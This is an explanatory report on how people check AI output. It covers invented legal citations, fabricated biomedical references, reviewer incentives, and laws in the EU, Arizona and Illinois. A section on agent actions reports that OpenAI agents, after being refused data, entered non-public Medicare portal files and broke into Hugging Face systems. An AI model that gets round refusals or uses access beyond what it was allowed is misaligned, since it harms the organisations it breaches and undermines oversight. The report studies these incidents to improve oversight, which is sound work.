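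### What a lookup can and cannot find

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions about AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, and 2,184 after an update on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involve people who represented themselves and 587 involve a lawyer.

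Self-represented people are an even larger group in Canada, where they account for 83% of the decisions examined in one review, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). In August 2026 the chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court said that their filings had become better written but contained more fictitious references, which the courts now have to check one by one. As with AI-written code, the recipients have to do the checking. *AI Debt* (2026) describes the same pattern in education and academic publishing.

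A quick lookup does not catch every wrong citation. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes citations to cases that don't exist from citations that lead to a real case with a different name. A reader who checks only that a citation leads to a case can miss the second kind. To find out whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument, someone has to read the decision, and readers may still disagree about what it means.

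Two English cases show that AI errors can require different kinds of checks. In a £16 million dispute between Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Looking up the ruling would have exposed the error. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) also describes an assault case in which a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. No database records what the victim's mother wanted to say, so someone checking that statement would have needed to ask her or see the officer's instructions to Copilot.

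In the Canadian database, 230 of 284 decisions (81%) involve rulings that do not exist. AI systems may make this error more often than other errors, but it is also the easiest to prove. A misleading summary of a real case is less likely to appear in the database, because the opponent has to notice it and persuade the judge that it is more than a difference of interpretation.

### Invented references in biomedical papers

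Peer reviewers and editors see a scientific paper before publication, but they may not look up every reference, and there is no opposing lawyer to check them. In *Fabricated Citations*, a letter to The Lancet, Topaz and colleagues (2026) measured how many invented references get through. They wrote a program to check about 2.5 million papers from an open collection of biomedical research, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026.

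*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited at least one nonexistent paper in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in 2026, up to 18 February, about ten times the 2023 rate. The audit did not establish how each fabricated reference arose. Language models are an obvious possible source because they are known to invent references, but Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research.

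According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the program flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as invented, with a precision of 91%, so roughly 3,700 were really invented and the rest were false alarms. Precision doesn't measure how many invented references the program missed. The program checked only references with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, which excluded 23% of all references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so invented references may well be more common among those excluded than among those checked.

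The audit came out on 7 May 2026, at least 11 weeks after publication for every paper in it and more than two years after publication for those from 2023. By then other researchers could already have read the papers and repeated the claims. A correction would still protect later readers, but it matters more for a reference that supports a recommended dose, which could endanger patients, than for one that supports a remark in the introduction, which probably couldn't. Hosseini, a researcher quoted in Library Journal infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026), points out that the audit did not distinguish between these uses. He considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations of real papers a bigger problem, and says that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

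### When the output is an action

A false citation does little harm until somebody relies on it, but an AI agent can cause harm directly, possibly before anyone reviews what it did.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. After Australian systems refused it some of the data it wanted, it gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It was 18 June in California and early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November:

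| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 pm | The agency has confirmed the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
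| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the access in its own records, during a review it began after another attack by its agents in July. The Australian government had not noticed it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

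The damage appears to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Nothing done in August or September could have prevented the access, but an earlier warning would have let the agency fix the weakness before someone else used it.

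About a month of the delay came after OpenAI knew. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributes this to "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia began its own checks on a Monday and confirmed the weakness the next day. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had responded at the same speed, the portal would have gone offline 29 days sooner. There is still a case for checking first, since a company that reports every suspicion would swamp other organisations with false alarms. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information.

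The email also went to a public mailbox for security tips, where it waited about 36 hours. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, says attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about 10 hours, down from two and a half years in the past, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If his figure is roughly right, checking the mailbox once a day can be too slow.

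OpenAI now monitors its agents live during tests. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that, according to Kwon, this let the company tell the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but the warning still came after the agent had acted. On 10 November the federal government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review of the Medicare case, including a deadline for companies to report such incidents.

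The victim of the July attack was the first to report it. OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report of August 2026. The disclosure came three days after the attack ended, too late to prevent the break-in, but OpenAI could still contain the agents once it knew they were responsible.

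The Medicare access happened 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had noticed it within a few days, the company would have had about three weeks to investigate why its agents were getting into other organisations' systems. It might not have found the cause in time, but discovering a minor incident late can remove the chance to prevent a more serious one.

The outcome was better in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. An open-source maintainer rejected harmful code before the project accepted it, and so before it could cause harm. No one at Services Australia had a similar chance to refuse what the agent did. We can't tell from one rejection how often maintainers stop harmful code.

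### What a collection of incidents leaves out

A lawyer who looks up an invented case and deletes it before filing rarely appears in any database, and neither does an invention that nobody notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two law firms each produce 100 drafts with a false citation:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer removes it before filing | 80 | 0 |
| Opponent or judge finds it after filing | 15 | 15 |
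| Nobody notices | 5 | 85 |

If every discovery after filing leads to a published decision, both firms have 15 entries in the database. Firm A's lawyers caught 80% of the errors before filing, and Firm B's caught none. Anyone who read only the entries would conclude that both firms always catch errors late.

Incident collections also rarely record how often people used the AI system. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares 955 documented US cases with about 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, and gets a rate of one in 41,000. But most of those 40 million may have involved no AI, and Clio notes that the count includes only errors that someone caught. If AI helped with one case in 20, and only one error in ten led to a decision in the database, the rate among AI-assisted cases would be about one in 210. Nobody knows the real values, but these two assumptions raise the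 estimate by a factor of 200.

The databases also can't show which AI systems are most prone to inventing cases. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 US entries involving a lawyer list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is named most often, but it may also be the tool lawyers use most.

Counts of the same problem can vary with what they include. Bot Mutiny reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reached 100 cases by late October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones and covers the whole United Kingdom.

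Growth in the number of reports is also hard to interpret. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that covers many kinds of AI failure. A report counted as overreliance only if all three models agreed that people had relied on an AI system without adequate checks. The number of such reports increased between 2015 and 2025, and they remained a substantial share of all reports. People may have become more careless, but the number would also rise if they were just as careful and used AI more, or if journalists reported more of the failures.

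Delays in finding errors tend to look shorter in a collection of incident reports than they are, especially for recent errors, because the collection leaves out errors that nobody has found yet or ever will. A public list drawn up at the end of August 2026 could have included the Hugging Face attack, which was disclosed within days. It would have omitted the Medicare access, which happened earlier but which the Australian government did not yet know about.

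A systematic search can find errors that nobody has complained about. Topaz and colleagues could calculate a rate because they searched a defined set of papers, including those that no reader had questioned. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for incidents involving its agents, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

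In both searches, the company that built the agents decided what to look for and held most of the evidence. Services Australia had some independent evidence in the portal's logs. On 18 September, its security staff were still reviewing those logs to check whether the agent had done anything that OpenAI's email left out.

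## Laws and professional rules: who is made responsible for checking

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers found the invented cases, but the passenger's lawyers were fined because they could have kept them out of the filing. A rule about checking AI output has to settle who is best placed to find an error, who may stop the output, and who is liable if an error gets through. Lawmakers often give all three roles to one person, usually the professional whose name is on the work, even though that person may lack the evidence or time to check it.

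### Five possible reviewers

The main candidates differ in what they can see and what they stand to gain:

| | Evidence they can see | What they know | What they gain by finding an error | Can they stop the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | The answer, any sources, their own situation | Often little about the subject | They avoid harm to themselves | Yes, by not acting on it |
| Professional who signs | The case file and reference works | The subject, but often not how the system fails | They avoid penalties and harm to a client, but lose time | Yes, before signing |
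| Developer or deployer | Logs, test results and complaints from many cases | How the system tends to fail | They avoid liability, but risk bad publicity | Yes, for many users at once |
| Independent auditor | Internal documents and past cases, if they get access | The technology and how to audit it | Usually a fee that doesn't depend on the result | Rarely |
| Person affected or opposing party | Facts about themselves, or the other side's filing | Anything from nothing to expert knowledge | Often a great deal | Seldom, but they can object or appeal |

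The developer builds the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital, uses it in its own work. A hospital can compare a recommendation with the patient's chart, which the developer usually can't see. The developer can notice when the same mistake has turned up in 50 hospitals.

People affected by a decision often have the strongest reason to look for an error, and may have evidence that nobody else has. A job applicant knows that she has the licence an AI system failed to find in her CV, but if she receives only a rejection, she won't know about the mistake. An opposing lawyer, by contrast, receives the whole filing and has time to answer it. Lawmakers can therefore make affected people useful reviewers by giving them the right to see the output and the reasons for it, and to reply before it takes effect.

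A professional who is fairly sure that an AI tool is wrong can still have a personal reason to follow it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who examines a thyroid lump and judges it harmless, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the tool's verdict may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and the specialist may be liable for the delay if the tool was right.

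Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* sets out conditions for effective review, such as time and authority. The specialist could have all of them and still benefit personally from agreeing with the tool.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

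1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For a system that ranks job applicants, a provider might add a button that restores a rejected candidate and tell employers to train the recruiters who will use it.

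The last two abilities on the list concern authority, and the third concerns interpretation. Article 14 doesn't mention how long an overseer should have for each case, or require that they see evidence beyond what the system selected. For example, a recruiter could have a working override button but only 20 seconds per applicant and nothing to read except the system's own summary of each CV.

The article requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors still misled physicians who had 20 hours of AI training.

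The law's effect will depend partly on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that the recruiter has an override button. In an experiment, testers could insert applications the system had wrongly rejected and count how many the recruiter restored.

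Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's recitals, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system.

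Because both people must confirm the match, this rule stops more false matches than a single check would, but it also rejects more true ones. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 30% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of false matches get past both, but at least one checker rejects 19% of true matches. If they compare the same two blurred photographs, they will probably make some of the same mistakes, and more than 9% of false matches will get through.

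The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats a second check as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so some of the people whom a mistake could harm most may not get the second check.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities:

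| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems on the market before the new dates generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore buy a hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without the provider having to meet Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

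### A lawyer's duty to check before filing

Lawyers already have a duty to check their own work, whatever tools they use. The American Bar Association applied its model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) reports that, under the opinion, lawyers should not rely on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task.

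Court filings require more checking. According to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*, lawyers must review AI output before they submit it and correct misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments, and any failure to include controlling authority (law the court must follow). Looking up every case in the draft won't reveal that a controlling authority is missing.

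The opinion also requires people who manage other lawyers, such as partners, to set clear policies on AI use and make sure their staff follow them. A partner therefore can't leave the matter to the junior who signs the brief.

Under one passage, a tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need "less independent verification or review", particularly when a lawyer's past experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on its results. Mississippi's bar has copied this wording. A commentary in the National Law Review objects to it because the technology's main professional risk is output that is plausible but false. The allowance is sensible for generating ideas, since the lawyer will research a promising idea before using it anyway.

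Past experience with a tool is a weaker reason for skipping checks. Suppose a tool invents one citation in 50. A lawyer who checks the first 50 has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong, and might then conclude that the tool is safe. If the lawyer then files a brief with 20 unchecked citations, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them does not exist.

Ezel's *What do the ethics rules require of a lawyer* quotes the opinion as making the lawyer "fully responsible" for the work, whatever level of review the lawyer chooses. For invented cases, it is reasonable to give the lawyer this duty, because the lawyer has access to a legal database, knows how to use it and decides when to file. The many court decisions about invented cases show that plenty of people who could have checked did not, so the threat of a penalty doesn't ensure that people check.

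### Arizona's rule for health insurers

Health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, either by denying "prior authorization" beforehand or by denying the claim afterward. Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The law took effect after 30 June 2026.

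The bill's final text does not mention AI. An earlier House version would have banned insurers from using AI to deny a claim or prior authorization on medical grounds, and made it unprofessional conduct for a health professional to issue a denial without individual review. Legislators dropped both provisions, so an insurer can still have an AI system recommend denials, as long as the medical director doesn't rely on the recommendation alone.

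Leaving AI out of the rule also helps patients. They don't have to prove that AI was involved, because the duty is the same whether the recommendation came from a language model, a spreadsheet or a clerk.

The review applies only to denials. If a system wrongly recommends approval, the insurer may lose money, but it can protect itself without a law. A wrong denial deprives the patient of treatment or makes them pay for it, and may save the insurer money. The statute therefore requires a check where the insurer has less reason to make one, but assigns it to someone who works for the insurer. It sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't specify which records the director must read.

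The doctor who requested the treatment has better evidence in one respect, having examined the patient. According to a legislative summary from the Arizona Legislature (2025), an insurer that denies prior authorization must send this doctor a written explanation, and the decision can be appealed. In the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human*, board member Michael Dunn says algorithm-driven denials are often obvious because they don't follow clinical logic. However, the association supported the law, and Dunn can only describe the denials he recognised. A wrong denial with a plausible reason would be harder to notice. Even when the doctor sees the mistake at once, the patient may have to wait for treatment until the appeal succeeds.

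Arizona has also stopped requiring medical directors to sign denials of prior authorization, although insurers must keep an internal record of who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. Regulators can still trace a denial to a named physician, but the doctor contesting it may not learn the name from the letter.

### Audits of developers

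The rules for lawyers and insurers concern particular outputs. Illinois's SB 315, adopted in 2026, instead requires audits of the largest developers of the most advanced AI systems. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that an independent auditor must check each year whether the developer complies with the Act and assess its internal controls. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

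Developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor's report covers whether the developer complied with the law's section on these frameworks, and makes recommendations. Akerman, another law firm, compares the Act to securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. The Act does not give the state power to decide which outputs are good or bad.

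Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. The auditor could find out whether the company ran the tests and followed its own rules about the results. But the same model could recommend a dangerous drug dose without breaching the framework, so a clean audit is no reason for a pharmacist to check less carefully.

Auditors under this law will have evidence that outsiders normally lack. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give them the materials they reasonably need, including the full text of documents it publishes with redactions. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, which can't depend on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

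The public learns less than the auditor does. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that developers must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The audit is also annual, so if a company stops following its framework in January, the auditor may not find out until the following winter.

The Act relies on the developer to report urgent cases. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, gives the deadline as 72 hours after the developer learns of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither deadline applies to an incident that nobody has noticed. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so injured people can't sue under it.

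### When the reviewer takes the blame

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) raises a more basic objection to making a person responsible for checking. He surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found that these policies are based on the assumption that people can do this well, but the evidence he reviews suggests that they can't.

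Green then argues that such a policy can do more harm than having none. Officials may adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm because a human reviewer will supposedly catch its mistakes. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who may have had no realistic way to prevent it. In a 2025 interview summarised in *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Green adds that reviewers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

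He would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show that using it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and to submit both claims to public review.

Many writers on medicine have reached similar conclusions. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) presents the legal scholar Nicholson Price's view that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint article in The Lancet in June 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues go further and call human review in health care "symbolic reassurance". They argue that clinicians often lack the conditions to question an AI system properly, and that a single reviewer may not see harms that fall on particular groups of patients. In many poorer countries, clinicians have so many patients that requiring constant human review is unrealistic and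 might add to the risk.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and giving communities the authority to suspend a harmful system. A community body could notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single consultation, such as a tool underestimating pain in one group of patients, but it couldn't act in time to stop a wrong dose due in 20 minutes.

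The results support Green only partly. In the two experiments where this can be counted, physicians stopped roughly a fifth to a third of an AI system's errors. That is too few for a reliable safeguard, but more than a symbolic contribution. Green's argument is strongest where an organisation has never measured what its reviewers catch.

The usual reply is that finding errors is only one reason to involve a person. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that high-stakes work would need human endorsement even if AI could check its own output perfectly. They define endorsement as understanding the content and accepting responsibility for its use. This reply matters more where AI systems working alone outperform the physicians who use them, a pattern that *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also notes.

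A patient can ask a named physician for reasons, complain about them and ask a licensing board to discipline them. But these benefits depend on the physician having had a real chance to decide. A physician who signs 300 recommendations a day without time to read them can give the patient little explanation.

Liu and colleagues accept that an endorser can understand a claim without being able to verify it. They propose that each reusable piece of AI-generated knowledge carry a record of its evidence, its limits and who has validated it. In their invented example, an engineer, Alice, confirms that a way of handling database connections causes trouble in busy web services. The record shows that nobody has validated the claim for batch processing, so a colleague can see what Alice has vouched for.

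One check could then serve many users. Liu and colleagues imagine one senior engineer validating something that 99 other developers rely on. That saves a lot of work if the engineer is right, but her endorsement also spreads any mistake she misses to all 99. The researchers have not yet tested whether records of such checks reduce errors.

Green and his critics disagree less than they seem to, because an organisation can make someone responsible for a decision without pretending that this person will find every mistake. It can have software, a second specialist or the opposing party look for the mistakes.

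### Finding, stopping and paying

The four rules assign the three roles differently:

| | Who should find the error | Who may stop the output | Who pays if they miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | The same person | Not specified in the article |
| ABA Opinion 512 | The lawyer | The lawyer | The lawyer is fully responsible |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | The medical director | Not specified in the statute |
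| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor, but only for breaches of the Act | Nobody, through the audit | The developer, for breaches |

Separating the role of holding an output from the role of judging it can make review faster. Finding a dangerous dose may take a pharmacist, but a hospital could let any nurse hold an order that looks strange until the pharmacist has seen it. If the nurse is wrong, the patient waits a few minutes. The hospital could still require someone with more expertise to release a held order.

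Who pays for the harm also affects how much checking gets done. As an invented example, suppose clinicians at a hospital review 1,000 AI recommendations, 40 of them seriously wrong. They catch 16 of the errors if they spend two minutes on each recommendation, and 30 if they spend ten. The extra time adds up to 133 hours, or about $13,300 at $100 an hour. If each missed error does $5,000 of harm, the extra time prevents $70,000 of harm. A hospital that has to pay for the harm saves money by providing the time. If the clinicians or patients bear that cost instead, the hospital saves $13,300 by rushing the reviews, even though the hospital, clinicians and patients are worse off overall.

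The best argument for the shift in liability that Abulibdeh and colleagues propose is that the hospital decides how many cases each clinician gets. But clinicians who never face consequences may stop reading carefully. Lawmakers could divide the cost according to who controlled the failure. The hospital would pay when the reviewer lacked the time or the evidence to check, and the reviewer would be liable for approving output without reading it despite having both.

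To apply such a rule, a court would need to know what the reviewer saw and how long they had. Mondaq's commentary warns that an approval record may show only that someone approved, not what information they had or whether they made their own assessment. If the hospital keeps only that kind of record, the name on it will be the easiest evidence to find, and the reviewer may get the blame for a queue the hospital created.

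## Applying the evidence: a procedure and three worked cases

Before using an AI system, a hospital can decide what its reviewers will see and how much time they will have, so that nobody has to reconstruct these details in court. The procedure below combines evidence from experiments, audits, workplace records and incidents, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

### Six steps

1. List the errors that would do serious harm, including things the output might leave out.
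2. For each error, name the independent evidence that would reveal it.
3. Name a reviewer who can get that evidence, interpret it and stop the output.
4. Compare the time needed for waiting, review and correction with the harm deadline.
5. Plant some errors and count how many the reviewer catches.
6. Decide whether to use the output, and with which check.

Steps 2 to 4 test the four conditions a reviewer needs to stop an error. If one of them fails, an organisation has five choices:

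| Choice | When it helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a more checkable output | The evidence exists but takes too long to find | The system gives the page of the dosing reference for each dose |
| Delay the output | The reviewer or the evidence will arrive later, and waiting is safe | A lawyer files on Thursday instead of Tuesday |
| Release it in stages | Harm shows up quickly in a small group | A company gives new software to 1% of its users first |
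| Make the action reversible | The error will come to light later | An office archives old files instead of deleting them |
| Don't use the output | None of the other choices works | A doctor decides without the system |

*Cheap AI Output Can Still Be Expensive Work. Here’s How to Tell* (Myers, 2026) gives similar advice, based on Myers's work at a firm that sets up AI systems for small businesses. He suggests estimating the checking time for a hard case instead of a polished demonstration, and holding off on automation if the check doesn't fit into the working day. He also suggests having reviewers name the decisive evidence before they see the system's recommendation, and practise rejecting outputs that the team almost sent out. He gives no data on whether these exercises work.

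### When a check pays

A check is worth its cost if

**p × c × L > R + (1 − p) × f × F**

On the left, p is the probability that an output contains a serious error, c is the share of those errors the reviewer catches in time, and L is the loss each catch prevents. On the right, R is the cost of reviewing one output, f is the false alarm rate, and F is the cost of resolving one false alarm.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft letters to customers. In this invented example, 2% of the letters contain a serious error, the reviewer catches 75% of those in time, and each catch avoids a loss of $2,000. The check then saves 0.02 × 0.75 × $2,000, or $30 per letter. Five minutes of the reviewer's time costs $10. False alarms on 5% of correct letters, at $40 each, add about $2, so the insurer spends about $12 per letter to save $30.

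If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the check saves only $7.50 per letter, which is less than it costs. It breaks even at an error rate of about 0.8%. But the insurer may be able to tell which letters are risky. If a fifth of the letters contain 80% of the errors, the error rate in that fifth is 2%, and checking only those letters pays as well as before.

The rule also applies to a second reviewer, but it counts only the errors the first one missed. At the original error rate, about 0.5% of letters still contain a serious error after the first review. A second reviewer who caught 75% of those would again save $7.50 and cost $12, and one who shared the first reviewer's errors would save less.

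### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The insurer's ordinary records don't show c. Airports can't get their screeners' catch rate from records either, because bombs and guns almost never turn up in real bags. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which the X-ray system adds a stored picture of a weapon to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who flags it learns immediately that it was a test, and the system records every hit and miss. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

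Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of the planted threats, but they may not catch real ones at the same rate. The researchers showed 600 of the test images to 51 screeners, who judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was much more common when the weapon was added to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%). A screener who learns to recognise fakes can get a good score without being good at finding weapons. Someone testing reviewers of AI output should therefore plant copies of errors that the AI system has made.

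Planted errors also have to be rare, because people miss more of what they seldom see. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew attention to this effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people in an artificial baggage task missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. The effect was even larger in later results from a baggage-screening game, where players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

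The effect also seems to occur among specialists at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, half of them with cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The second reading was in a laboratory with no patients waiting, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

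*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the published average effect may be too high.

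This research concerns images, and the effect may not carry over to reading treatment plans. If it does, experiments in which half of the AI's answers are wrong will overestimate how many errors people catch at work. A hospital would also get an overestimate if it tested its pharmacists for one afternoon with errors in half of the orders. Planting a few errors a week in the normal queue would give it a more realistic figure.

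Planted errors may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 test displays that always had a T and showed the students where it was. When the target could be a T or an O, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the test displays. A pharmacist whose planted errors are all wrong doses may therefore get better at noticing wrong doses but not missing blood tests.

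It is less clear whether this improvement comes with more false alarms. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in the students' first experiment. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study of seven remedies, in which the only one that worked, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not make breast screening more sensitive than having two people read each image. Planted cases are more useful as a measurement than as a replacement for a second reader.

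A planted error must never reach a patient. Evans and colleagues guarded against this by using fictitious names and keeping the cases out of the official record. The organisation also has to use the results of these tests. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that airports were not sending complete threat-projection results to the national database, which limited the use of those results for training.

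The number of planted errors matters too. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

### What a clean sample leaves open

The insurer can estimate the error rate p by carefully checking a random sample of letters. Suppose it checks 300 out of 10,000 and finds no errors. If 1% of all letters were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. But a rate of 1% would still mean 100 wrong letters.

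This sample is too small even to decide whether routine checking pays. The break-even rate was 0.8%, and the insurer would need about 375 clean letters to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 clean letters, which is three times as many letters as it has.

The calculation also assumes that the checker finds every error in the sample. If the checker finds only 75% of them, the upper limit for 300 clean letters rises from about 1% to 1.3%. The result applies only to the system that wrote those letters, so the insurer needs a new sample when its supplier changes the model.

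### A medication recommendation

Take the order for 250 mL of concentrated saline, with the infusion due in 20 minutes. The first three steps might give this table:

| Serious error | Independent evidence | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is too large | A dosing reference | A program, or the pharmacist |
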